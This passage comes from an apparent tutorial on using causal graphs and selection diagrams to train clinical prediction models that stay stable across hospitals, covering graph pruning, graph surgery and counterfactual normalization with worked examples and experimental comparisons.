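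Some nodes stand for hidden variables, which nobody recorded. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that a causal graph must include any common cause of two variables already in it, even if the data contain no information about that cause. Income would therefore belong in this graph even if a survey had not asked about it.

Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets its value given its direct causes. The joint distribution is the product of these mechanisms:

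P(income, diet, exercise, weight) = P(income) · P(diet | income) · P(exercise | income) · P(weight | diet, exercise)

If a city opens free gyms, P(exercise | income) changes and the other three factors may stay the same. The definitions of covariate, label and concept shift treat all the inputs as one block X, so they cannot locate a change this precisely.

Two variables can be associated even if neither causes the other, depending on the paths between them. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Only open paths carry association. Conditioning on a variable, which means comparing only cases that share its value, can open or close a path. A model conditions on all its inputs, because it makes a separate prediction for each combination of their values.

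| Middle variable | Example | Without conditioning on it | With conditioning on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in a chain | exercise → cholesterol → heart attack | Open | Closed |
| Common cause | diet ← income → exercise | Open | Closed |
| Common effect, or collider | diet → weight ← exercise | Closed | Open |

The rule for colliders is the least intuitive. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) illustrates it with two coins. Neither toss affects the other, but suppose someone keeps only the pairs with at least one tail. If the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails. If the first shows tails, the second shows tails only half the time. Selecting pairs by a common effect has created an association between the coins.

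Glymour describes the same problem in early studies of COVID-19. Healthcare workers often got tested because of their jobs, while other people were more likely to get tested if they were severely ill. Among those tested, working in healthcare therefore appeared to protect against severe disease.

Conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path. A longer path is closed if at least one variable along it is closing it. A set of variables d-separates two others if conditioning on the set closes every path between those two. They are then independent given the set, however strong or weak the arrows are. If a path stays open, they are usually associated, though effects can happen to cancel.

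### Marking what may change

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, labeled S and usually drawn as squares, that mark possible differences between environments. Pearl and Bareinboim introduced these diagrams to decide when the results of an experiment in one population carry over to another, and Subbaswamy and colleagues adapted them to prediction. An arrow from an S node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between environments, and such a variable is called mutable. The aspirin example has one such arrow, S → aspirin.

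A variable with no arrow from S is assumed to have the same mechanism in every environment. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this assumption requires more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph. Adding an arrow from S to every variable would avoid it, but then the environments would share no mechanism and nothing learned in one would apply in another.

A model that predicts an outcome Y from a set of inputs Z is stable if

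P(Y | Z, S) = P(Y | Z)

In words, once the inputs are known, it makes no difference which environment the patient comes from. The graphical test has three steps:

1. List every path from S to the outcome.
2. For each path, work out whether conditioning on the model's inputs leaves it open or closed.
3. If every path is closed, the model is stable. If any path is open, treat the model as unstable.

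### An X-ray model that needs to know the department

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, consider a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and its style features, such as text on the image, orientation and colouring. Each hospital department has its own equipment and protocols, and these may change. The departments also see different patients. The graph therefore has arrows from department to both pneumonia and style, from pneumonia and style to the image, and from S to style. Two paths lead from S to pneumonia:

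- S → style ← department → pneumonia
- S → style → image ← pneumonia

Suppose the model uses the image and the style features, but nobody recorded the department. Style is a collider on the path through department, so conditioning on it opens that path. The model learns to use style as evidence of the department, and therefore of pneumonia. That evidence becomes misleading when a department changes its equipment.

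Adding the department as an input makes the model stable. Department is a common cause on the path that was open, so conditioning on it closes that path. The other path is also closed, because the model conditions on style, which is a link in a chain on that path.

The model would become unstable again if a cautious developer dropped the style features because they vary. With only the image and the department as inputs, conditioning on the image opens the path through it, and nothing closes that path. The model could then no longer separate unusual image features caused by the disease from those caused by the department's style.

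This result holds only if the graph has no arrow from S to pneumonia. Zech and colleagues, for example, found that pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If such differences remain after accounting for department, the graph needs an arrow from S directly to pneumonia, and no set of inputs can block that path. Even without that arrow, a model has learned nothing about departments absent from its training data.

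### Lung cancer, smoking and aspirin

The graph for the lung cancer example from Subbaswamy and colleagues has arrows from smoking to lung cancer and aspirin, and from lung cancer and aspirin to chest pain. With S → aspirin added, two paths lead from S to lung cancer:

- Through smoking: S → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer
- Through chest pain: S → aspirin → chest pain ← lung cancer

| Inputs | Path through smoking | Path through chest pain | Result |
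|---|---|---|---|
| None | Closed | Closed | Stable |
| Aspirin | Open | Closed | Unstable |
| Chest pain | Open | Open | Unstable |
| Aspirin and chest pain | Open | Closed | Unstable |
| Smoking and chest pain | Closed | Open | Unstable |
| Smoking, aspirin and chest pain | Closed | Closed | Stable |

Using chest pain as an input opens even the path through smoking, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin, the collider on that path. The records do not show who smokes, so the rows with smoking are unavailable and the only stable choice is to use no inputs at all. The next section explains how to train a model in this situation.

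An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 20% of patients smoke, and 5% of smokers and 0.5% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Hospital A gives aspirin to 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, while Hospital B gives it to 20% of both groups. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with lung cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, these figures fall to 40% and 5%.

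| Patients | Share with lung cancer at Hospital A | Share with lung cancer at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| On aspirin | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| With chest pain | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Smokers on aspirin | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The risk among aspirin users falls by more than half from Hospital A to Hospital B, although the disease is equally common at both. The risk among patients with chest pain changes much less, but chest pain also fails the test. The graph shows only whether a relationship can change, so developers need numbers, or at least plausible ranges, to find out by how much.

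### From a problem to a plan

Butler and colleagues make this check part of a four-stage process. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Developers train it on research data and then offer it to clinics.

1. In problem conceptualisation, clinicians and engineers choose the outcome, the inputs and the intended environments. The inputs here are p-tau217, a biomarker for Alzheimer's disease, and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for its symptoms.
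2. In causal description, they draw the graph. Neurodegeneration, which is hidden, affects the biomarker, the prescription and the later severity of dementia. Some clinics prescribe donepezil at the first signs of disease and others wait until symptoms are advanced, so S points to donepezil. A model trained where doctors wait will treat a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is near, and will overestimate the risk where they prescribe early.
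3. In feasibility analysis, the team checks which inputs are stable, whether they predict well enough, and whether the plan fits its budget and privacy rules. Using donepezil opens the path S → donepezil ← neurodegeneration → severe dementia. The biomarker alone leaves it closed.
4. In choosing a deployment strategy, the team decides to use only the biomarker. If it had data from the clinics before release, it could keep donepezil and adjust for the local prescribing policy.

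A team may repeat these stages. If the biomarker alone predicts poorly, for example, the team can look for another stable input, or test how much accuracy the model that uses donepezil loses under different prescribing policies. If the loss is small, keeping the unstable input may be reasonable.

Knowing the form of a shift can also help people correct for it. In electroencephalography, which records electrical activity in the brain, the reference voltage can drift and add a similar error to readings from nearby regions. Technicians can largely cancel this error by using the differences between readings.

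### Missing arrows and hidden selection

Choosing the biomarker makes sense only if the graph has no arrow from donepezil to severe dementia. If the drug makes severe symptoms less likely within two years, the graph needs that arrow, which creates a new path, S → donepezil → severe dementia. This path is open unless the model uses donepezil, but using donepezil opens the path through neurodegeneration. In that case, no set of inputs is stable, and even the average rate of severe dementia would vary with prescribing policy.

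Training data can expose some missing arrows, because a graph implies that certain variables are independent once others are held constant. If the records in the lung cancer example included smoking, the graph would imply that lung cancer is equally common among smokers who take aspirin and smokers who don't. A clear difference would show that the graph is wrong, perhaps because heavier smokers are more likely to get aspirin, but not which arrow or variable is missing. Without smoking in the records, the graph implies no independence among the three recorded variables, so it can't be tested this way.

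Sometimes two graphs fit the same data but lead to different conclusions. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying the results of a treatment trial in Los Angeles to New York. Language skills differ between the cities. Age affects both language skills and the response to treatment, but neither study recorded it. Language skills may differ because New Yorkers are older, and then the average effect of the treatment may differ too. But if New Yorkers are the same age and just learn the language earlier, the effect is the same. The recorded data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

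A hospital's selection of patients is easy to leave out of a graph because the people it turns away do not appear in its records. Butler and colleagues describe a specialised hospital that admits patients with heart failure or severe asthma, which they assume are independent in the general population. Because both conditions lead to admission, admission is a collider, and a dataset of admitted patients is conditioned on it. Asthma then appears to protect against readmission for heart failure, because patients without asthma had to have worse heart failure to be admitted. This association would change at a community hospital with a looser admission policy.

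One remedy is to weight each patient by the inverse of their probability of admission. A patient from a group with a 25% chance of admission would count four times. Estimating these probabilities requires data on people who were not admitted.

### Mechanisms that nobody marked

Developers cannot detect a missing arrow from S using data from a single environment. With data from two hospitals, they can estimate the same mechanism at each, such as P(aspirin | smoking), and compare the results. This works only if the records include the variable's direct causes (here, smoking), and it detects only differences between those two hospitals. A later section covers methods that extend this idea by learning from several datasets.

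Pearl and Bareinboim advise adding an arrow from S wherever a difference might exist. This caution can reduce accuracy. Suppose the lung cancer records include smoking, but the developers worry that hospitals record chest pain differently. If they add S → chest pain, they can no longer use chest pain, because conditioning on it opens the path S → chest pain ← lung cancer. If they also add S → lung cancer, no stable model remains.

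### Experts who disagree

A graph with 10 variables has 45 pairs of variables, and one with 20 has 190. For each pair, someone must decide whether to draw an arrow and in which direction. Published graphs often come with little explanation of these decisions. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 graphs from 66 studies. For 50 of the graphs, the studies did not state what evidence supported the arrows, and they reported input from experts for only 11. In 39 cases, the analysis adjusted for different variables from those the graph indicated. Most of these graphs were for estimating causal effects, but a predictive model built from an equally undocumented graph would be just as hard to check.

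*Reflection on modern methods* describes a more careful procedure. It takes experts through brainstorming, refinement, feedback on graphs drawn from the literature, and reconciliation, and it produces a set of graphs rather than one. *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure* also recommends drawing several graphs, to show doubts about the presence and direction of arrows and about unmeasured variables. It warns against copying arrows from research done elsewhere, because income, for example, may affect access to care where patients pay large fees but not in a well-run national health service. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) discusses asking many experts about pairs of variables and finding the graph that best represents their answers.

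To prevent failures, it is safer to keep the competing graphs and run the stability test on each. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria suggest something similar when data cannot single out one graph. Many disagreements between graphs will not affect the result. For example, if smoking, aspirin and chest pain are all recorded, the lung cancer model is stable whether or not smoking also causes chest pain directly. But when two graphs disagree about whether donepezil delays severe dementia, the biomarker model passes the test on one and fails it on the other, so the team knows to investigate that question.

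### Images, text and organisations

Graphs are harder to apply to images, because the relevant variables are not separate inputs. Butler and colleagues discuss a model that detects skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around suspicious areas, and their marking habits vary. In the graph, the disease affects the skin's appearance, which affects both the markings and the image, and the markings also affect the image. A developer cannot simply drop the markings as an input, because the model receives them as part of the image.

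Editing the markings out of the training images is a partial remedy. It also provides a test, since a prediction that changes when the markings are removed must have depended on them. But editing works only for differences that someone has noticed, and Zech and colleagues found signs of the hospital in most regions of an X-ray. Another partial remedy is to train on images from several clinics and penalise the model for relying on features that vary between them.

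Even with a correct graph, developers may not know whether the trained network respects it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 82 studies, concludes that researchers have largely not verified whether the features such networks learn correspond to causes or only to correlations that happen to be stable. Standard measures such as the AUC do not directly test this. The review also warns that forcing a model to ignore differences between clinics can remove medically useful differences between patients. For text, developers may not even know how to describe a shift in dialect or in ways of reporting symptoms, let alone draw it in a graph.

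Causal graphs also have difficulty with feedback. *Lost without a cause*, a commentary in favour of these graphs, accepts that nobody can draw a perfect one and notes that acyclic graphs leave out feedback between variables. Such a graph would omit the loop in which a sepsis alarm changes treatment and is later retrained on the results. A partial solution is to draw separate nodes for different times, so that this year's alarms affect this year's treatments, which affect next year's alarms. This is allowed because, as *Building causal models in pain research* explains, the rule against loops only forbids a variable from causing itself at the same or an earlier time.

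Other organisational changes may affect too many mechanisms to represent with a few arrows. A new waiting-time target, for example, could alter which patients a hospital admits, which tests its doctors order and how carefully its nurses keep records. If the graph leaves out such a change, the first sign may be a rise in errors after release that none of the marked mechanisms explains. Butler and colleagues therefore suggest studying an institution's procedures and its staff's skills alongside the causal model.

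## Training a model that ignores a known shift

In the lung cancer example, the stability test rules out every recorded input, so a stable model can only give every patient the same risk. Subbaswamy, Saria and their co-authors call dropping unstable inputs "graph pruning". They developed two techniques, graph surgery and counterfactual normalization, that recover some of what pruning discards. Both need a causal graph that marks what may vary. Pruning can use such a graph too, but some versions instead find stable inputs by comparing data from several training environments. None of the three methods needs data from the deployment environment.

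### Graph pruning

Pruning means finding a stable set of recorded inputs, Z, and training a model on those inputs alone. If several sets are stable, the developers choose the one that predicts best on held-out training data. The model estimates P(T | Z), the ordinary conditional distribution of the target T (the outcome to be predicted) given Z. Training data always determine this distribution, and developers can fit it with any learning method.

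The drawback of dropping an input is that the model loses the input's stable relationships along with the unstable ones. For example, aspirin's link to smoking is unreliable, but its effect on pain is the same everywhere, and a model that drops aspirin can use neither. Pruning also does not work when the mechanism that generates the target varies.

### Graph surgery

Graph surgery uses the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing that a patient takes aspirin is evidence that the patient smokes. If a hospital assigned aspirin by lottery, taking it would not be evidence of smoking, but it would still relieve pain. The notation do(A) means setting aspirin use A in this way, and a distribution that contains it is called an interventional distribution. The developers calculate from ordinary records, without changing any patient's treatment, what they would see if the prescribing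 habit did not exist.

With K for smoking, T for lung cancer and C for chest pain, the aspirin graph gives this product of mechanisms:

P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A)

Only P(A | K), the prescribing habit, varies between hospitals. Surgery deletes that factor, which corresponds to cutting every arrow into aspirin. Summing over smokers and non-smokers then removes K and leaves

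P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

The sign ∝ means that the two values, for cancer and no cancer, still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Both factors on the right can be estimated without knowing who smokes.

### The aspirin example in numbers

Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 12.5% of all patients have it. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. Aspirin halves these rates to 40% and 10%. At North Hospital, 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers take aspirin. At South Hospital, 10% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers take it.

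Among 20,000 patients at North, 1,650 with cancer take aspirin, and 660 of them have pain. Another 7,350 without cancer take aspirin, and 735 of them have pain. A patient at North with both aspirin and pain therefore has cancer with probability 660/1,395, or 47.3%. The same count at South gives 240/1,080, or 22.2%. Surgery gives

(0.125 × 0.4) / (0.125 × 0.4 + 0.875 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.1375 = 36.4%

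at both hospitals.

| Patient | True probability at North | True probability at South | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, pain | 47.3% | 22.2% | 36.4% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 13.0% | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| No aspirin, pain | 25.1% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| No aspirin, no pain | 2.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |

Surgery's predictions are stable, but they don't match the true probabilities at either hospital. They would be exactly right only at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking. A doctor at North who quoted 36.4% to a patient who takes aspirin and has pain would understate the risk.

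The error used to compare models is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer), averaged over all patients. The last column gives each model's worst-case risk, its highest error under any rule for prescribing aspirin to smokers and non-smokers.

| Model | Error at North | Error at South | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, trained at North | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
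| Graph surgery | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Graph pruning (12.5% for everyone) | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The ordinary model has slightly lower error than surgery at the home hospital, but its error at South is higher by a larger margin. The pruned model is perfectly stable but does worse than the ordinary model under every possible prescribing policy, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a model. Surgery's error also differs between the two hospitals, even though its prediction for a given patient is the same at both.

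### The algorithm, step by step

In larger graphs it is not obvious which formula to use, or whether one exists. The algorithm of Subbaswamy and colleagues searches for one.

1. Redraw the graph with recorded variables only. A double-headed arrow replaces each hidden common cause, so cancer ↔ aspirin takes the place of smoking. The recorded variables that S points to are the mutable variables, M.
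2. List every subset Z of the recorded variables that are neither mutable nor the target. With n such variables there are 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one.
3. For each subset, ask whether the training distribution determines P(T | Z, do(M)). An existing procedure called the ID algorithm answers this, and supplies a formula if the answer is yes.
4. For each subset, also try a version that intervenes on the target. This sometimes works where the previous step fails, and it is the only option when the target itself is mutable.
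5. Fit each formula to the training data, with any suitable model, and measure its loss on held-out data from the training environment.
6. Return the fitted formula with the lowest loss. If no subset yielded a formula, return FAIL.

In the aspirin example, chest pain is the only variable left for step 2. The empty subset gives P(T), the pruned model, and the subset with chest pain gives P(T) · P(C | T, A), which has the lower loss.

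Step 3 checks whether an interventional distribution is identifiable, which means that every causal model that fits both the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables implies the same interventional distribution. Hidden common causes can prevent this. In the version of the previous section's dementia model where donepezil itself delays severe dementia, hidden neurodegeneration affects the prescription, the biomarker and the outcome. If patients on donepezil do badly, the drug may be useless, or it may be helping people who would otherwise have done even worse. The records fit both explanations, even with the biomarker included, so the algorithm returns FAIL.

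Recording another variable can sometimes turn failure into success. Suppose the clinics recorded each patient's prescribed dose M and the resulting level of the drug in the blood, Z, and the dose affected dementia only through that level. The graph would then have the form S → M → Z → T, with a hidden common cause of M and T, a pattern known as the front-door graph. No set of inputs is stable in it, but surgery has a formula:

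P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σₘ P(T | m, Z) · P(m)

The formula averages the risk at a given blood level over all the doses in the training data. It would be wrong if patients with worse neurodegeneration forgot their tablets, because neurodegeneration would then affect the blood level directly.

When the target is mutable, surgery can return a stable output that is misleading as a probability. If the rate of lung cancer also varies between hospitals, the algorithm has to delete P(T) as well and use P(C | T, A) alone. For a patient with aspirin and pain, this gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, which would be right only where half of all patients had cancer. A hospital could combine this output with its own cancer rate to get a usable probability, but that rate is deployment data.

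### What the guarantees cover

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any estimator it returns is stable, and complete, meaning that if it returns FAIL, no stable surgery estimator exists for that graph. They also prove that every stable pruned model is a special case of surgery, so surgery never fails where pruning works. These results assume that the graph is correct. The completeness result does not cover methods that make further assumptions, such as counterfactual normalization.

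Stability does not guarantee a low worst-case risk. A predictor is minimax optimal if no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk over all the environments that the selection diagram allows. For continuous outcomes and squared error, the paper proves that surgery is minimax optimal under either of two conditions, provided that it uses all the non-mutable inputs and that this version is identifiable.

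- The formula reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution on some subset of the inputs, as in pruning.
- The formula does not depend on the values of the mutable variables, as with dose and blood level.

The aspirin formula meets neither condition, because it predicts 8.7% for patients without pain who take aspirin and 3.4% for those who don't. It is still minimax optimal with these particular numbers. Its worst case is a hospital where everyone takes aspirin, and no model could do better there because the formula's predictions equal the true probabilities.

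In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved that using all the stable information can also be worse than ignoring some of it. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, a diagnostic test is positive for all of them and for a quarter of the others, and doctors differ in whom they test. The surgery estimator predicts a 50% chance of disease after a positive result, 0% after a negative one and 20% for untested patients. If the doctors at some hospital tested all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, its mean squared error would be 0.178. Predicting 20% for everyone would give a lower error, 0.16. No real hospital works like that, but a worst case over every possible testing policy includes it.

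This exposes a weakness in the algorithm's last step, which picks the formula that does best in the training environment. Liu and colleagues instead estimated each formula's worst-case risk and chose the formula with the lowest. They tested both rules on predicting how much Alzheimer's disease affects daily functioning, using brain scans, demographic data and genes. They divided 757 samples into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. The highest error in any test group was 1.399 for an ordinary model, 1.069 for surgery and 0.890 for their method. Formulas that did better on held-out training data tended to have higher worst-case risk.

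Surgery still reduced the ordinary model's worst error by about a quarter, which is evidence in its favour. But the groups were small (the youngest had only 27 samples), and the researchers repeated the split only three times. They also derived the graph from the data rather than from experts.

The search is also slow. With 25 stable variables, there are about 34 million subsets, and Liu and colleagues estimated that trying them all would take 6.4 years. They cut this to 42 hours by grouping subsets that must have the same worst-case risk and treating each group as a single subset.

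### Counterfactual normalization

Subbaswamy and Saria's earlier method corrects the inputs instead of deleting a mechanism. In their example, a hospital screens for meningitis, which can make blood pressure drop dangerously low. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure, and doctors prescribe them to smokers with heart disease. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis but is missing from the records, so both the drug and the blood pressure reading are unstable inputs.

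The model therefore predicts from the blood pressure the patient would have had without the drug. If beta blockers lower pressure by 15 points and a patient on them reads 95, the model uses 110. This value is a counterfactual, because nobody observed it. It still reflects the effect of meningitis on blood pressure, but not the effect of the drug.

The method first removes every input that has an open unstable path to the target. If a removed input's unstable paths all enter it through recorded causes, the developers then subtract the effects of those causes and restore the corrected version. They can't repair an input if an unstable path leaves it through one of its effects.

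To subtract an effect, the developers must fit an equation that predicts the variable from its causes. Subbaswamy and Saria assume that the effects of different causes add up, with no interactions. A drug that lowered blood pressure more in patients with meningitis than in others would violate this assumption. In one simulation, they added noise to the corrected values. Once the noise was large, the normalized model did worse at the new hospital than a model that kept the unstable inputs.

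In a simulation with good corrections, the normalized model had an AUC of 0.96 at the source hospital and 0.97 at the new one, while an ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

The researchers also tested it on real records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had sepsis with impaired blood clotting. The input to correct was a clotting measure, which drugs such as anticoagulants also change. To create a shift, they discarded 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, so that treatment became a sign of sepsis. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalises false alarms heavily when a disease is rare. The ordinary model scored higher on test data with the same distortion (0.45 against 0.38), but the normalized model scored higher on undistorted data (0.30 against 0.24).

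Both scores fell partly because sepsis was rarer in the undistorted data (1.4% against 2%), which lowers this measure. The comparison between the two models is fair because both were tested on the same patients. But the researchers created the shift themselves and knew its form, so the test shows that the method can remove a correctly described shift, but it doesn't show that hospitals differ in this way.

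### A hierarchy of stable distributions

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria arranged these methods in three levels by how precisely they can remove arrows from the graph. Pruning works by conditioning, which can only close whole paths. Surgery removes all the arrows into a variable, including any stable ones. Counterfactuals can remove a single arrow. The ideal stable model would remove only the unstable arrows. Each level can express everything the levels below it can.

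| | Graph pruning | Graph surgery | Counterfactual normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts from | A stable subset of the inputs | An interventional distribution | Stable inputs and corrected versions of unstable ones |
| Keeps in the aspirin example | The overall cancer rate | The cancer rate, and how pain depends on cancer and aspirin | The pain a patient would have without aspirin |
| Assumes, besides any causal graph it uses | The target's mechanism does not vary | The distribution is identifiable | The fitted equations are right and effects add up |
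| Main cost | Can discard nearly everything | A large search, which may end in FAIL | Wrong corrections can do more harm than the shift |

The higher levels preserve more information but need stronger assumptions. A pruned model still accurately describes its training data even if the graph is wrong, whereas a surgery model may not describe any hospital.

### The 2019 experiments

Subbaswamy and colleagues first tested surgery on simulated data from the aspirin graph, with continuous variables and linear effects. They compared it with ordinary regression and with causal transfer learning, the pruning method from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), which compares several training environments to identify stable inputs. Both of these methods used 10,000 samples from ten environments, while surgery used 1,000 from one.

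The researchers then varied how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. When the effect was close to its strength in the training environments, ordinary regression had the lowest error. As the effect moved further from that strength, regression's error grew quickly, while the surgery method's error stayed flat. In 70% of 500 repetitions, the pruning method failed to detect the instability and kept all the inputs.

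How impressive this result is depends on how far the test strengths were from the training strengths. The researchers drew the training strengths from a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them lay between −3 and 3, but the test strengths ran from −100 to 100. It is hard to think of a real habit that becomes thirty times stronger from one hospital to another, though a few may reverse. The simulation confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real shifts are large enough to make surgery worth using.

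The second test was to predict bike rentals from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed, using 17,379 hourly records from two years. Within each year, the researchers trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. In their graph, they marked temperature, humidity and wind as mutable and influenced by hidden seasonal factors. They also added anchor regression to the comparison, which protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The table gives the mean squared error, with the lowest in each row in bold.

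| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | **20.5** | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | **23.2** | **23.2** | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | **29.9** |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | **28.2** |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | **32.2** | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | **39.2** | 46.1 | 39.5 |
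| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | **46.7** | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | **44.4** |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. In two others it was clearly worse than ordinary regression, by 3.6 points in the first season of year 2 and by 7.1 in the third. Its average error over the eight tests was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Its highest error was also above theirs, although its main claimed advantage is a better worst case.

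The paper fairly calls this performance competitive, but the most likely explanation for the bad seasons is that the graph was wrong. Later that year, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria split the same data by month and found that surgery's performance was highly unstable. They concluded that the graph or the assumed shift might not hold, and they suspected that the way people decide to rent bikes also changes with the season. If so, the target is mutable, and the graph was missing the arrow that represents this.

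### Stability against average performance

The same three authors used the bike data again to measure how much accuracy a model loses by relying only on stable inputs. This time they chose the inputs with a data-driven search, which selected humidity and wind speed. They trained one model on these two inputs and another on all the inputs, using one season at a time, and tested both on the other seasons. In the training season, the median error was 41 for the stable model and 37 for the model with all the inputs.

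In the other seasons the ordinary model was still better on average, with an error of 51 against 58 for the stable model. But its errors varied much more, differing by 105 between its best and worst tests, against 35 for the stable model. Someone planning bike deliveries over many seasons would choose the ordinary model, unless avoiding one terrible season mattered more than the average. The search for stable inputs used held-out data from all the seasons, including the ones in the test, so this isn't a clean trial of prevention.

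Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria explain the trade-off for linear systems with normally distributed noise. In these systems, a stable model has the same error in every environment. The best model for a given environment uses the local strength of the unstable relationship. If that strength is zero, the two models are equally good. As the relationship grows stronger, the best local model's error falls towards zero while the stable model's stays the same, so the stable model loses the most accuracy where the relationship it ignores is most informative.

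An ordinary model falls between these. It has learned how strong the relationship is in the training environment, so it outperforms the stable model there and under shifts up to some size in either direction. Its error rises steeply under larger shifts.

The important quantity is how often deployment falls outside that safe band, and the authors suggest that developers express their expectations as a probability distribution. In their simulation, the training strength was 5, and they drew the deployment strength from a normal distribution centred on that value. The ordinary model was better on average when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its worst case was worse at every standard deviation they tried.

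They also propose a compromise in which developers start from a stable model and add unstable inputs back one at a time, as long as each addition lowers the expected error over the environments they consider likely. This requires guessing the size of future shifts, which stable models were meant to make unnecessary. A rough guess may still be better than requiring full stability, which implicitly assumes that a model should be protected against shifts of any size.

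Training a model to ignore a shift does not help when the environments barely differ. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* reports that, on a set of school records, its method did no better than pooling the training data, and suggests that the schools were too similar for the method to help.

### Newer tests and extensions

Work from 2026 mostly tries to keep the protection while giving up less accuracy. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note that, on realistic benchmarks, ordinary training frequently beats methods that rely on stable relationships. They say this happens because the available training environments usually do not reveal which inputs are stable, and because those inputs, even when identified, may predict too weakly to be useful.

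They propose keeping several candidate models and using a few labelled samples from the deployment environment to choose between them. In their skin cancer example, two causes of the disease are stable inputs, one symptom shows differently on different skin tones, and nobody knows whether a second symptom varies. One candidate uses only the causes, and the other adds the uncertain symptom. The uncertainty about the graph then becomes a choice between two models, which is much easier than training a new one.

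For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove how many labelled samples this takes. The number is inversely proportional to the gap in error between the candidates, so halving the gap doubles the number needed. If the gap is too small for the available samples, no method can reliably exploit the candidates. Large shifts produce large gaps, which supports the older claim that causal knowledge helps most when environments differ a lot. However, the approach is not purely preventive, because it can't be used until outcomes are available from the place of use.

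Other methods let developers adjust the degree of stability. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes a setting that moves a linear model gradually from ordinary regression towards the causal solution. Developers choose its value by cross-validation. Moving towards the causal solution reduces bias but can make the estimates noisier, especially when the training environments differ only slightly. A developer with a small dataset could therefore lose accuracy both from the noise and from the discarded information.

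*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) builds on a later formulation of mechanism shifts by Subbaswamy and others, and produces prediction intervals instead of single predictions. It assumes that the way an outcome shows up in a measurement, given the context, is the same everywhere. The aspirin example makes the same kind of assumption by treating P(C | T, A) as fixed. A doctor could use an interval to see how uncertain a stable prediction is, which isn't possible with 36.4% alone.

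*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library, deals with provenance shift, where the link between an outcome and the source of the data changes. Zech and colleagues' pooled X-ray model had this problem. The library's documentation shows that if a model's predictions are independent of the source among patients with the same outcome, its risk (average error) depends only on how well it predicts each outcome and how common that outcome is overall. The risk would not change if a different hospital had the sicker patients, provided the overall rate of pneumonia stayed the same, but it could change if pneumonia became more common everywhere.

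## Training when the shift is not known in advance

Graph surgery and counterfactual normalization both start from a graph that marks what may change. Developers who cannot draw such a graph but have data from several environments can look for relationships that held in all of them. If they have only one dataset, they can decide how large a shift to guard against and train for the worst case among shifts up to that size. Researchers usually compare these methods with ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, which pools all the data and minimizes the average loss.

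### Relationships that hold in every training environment

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. If the records include every direct cause of an outcome, and the outcome's own mechanism does not change, then P(outcome | causes) is the same in every environment, however much the causes vary. The method uses this fact in reverse to find the causes:

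1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether its relationship to the outcome is the same in all the training environments.
3. Return only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable relationship at most 5% of the time, the method returns only true causes at least 95% of the time.

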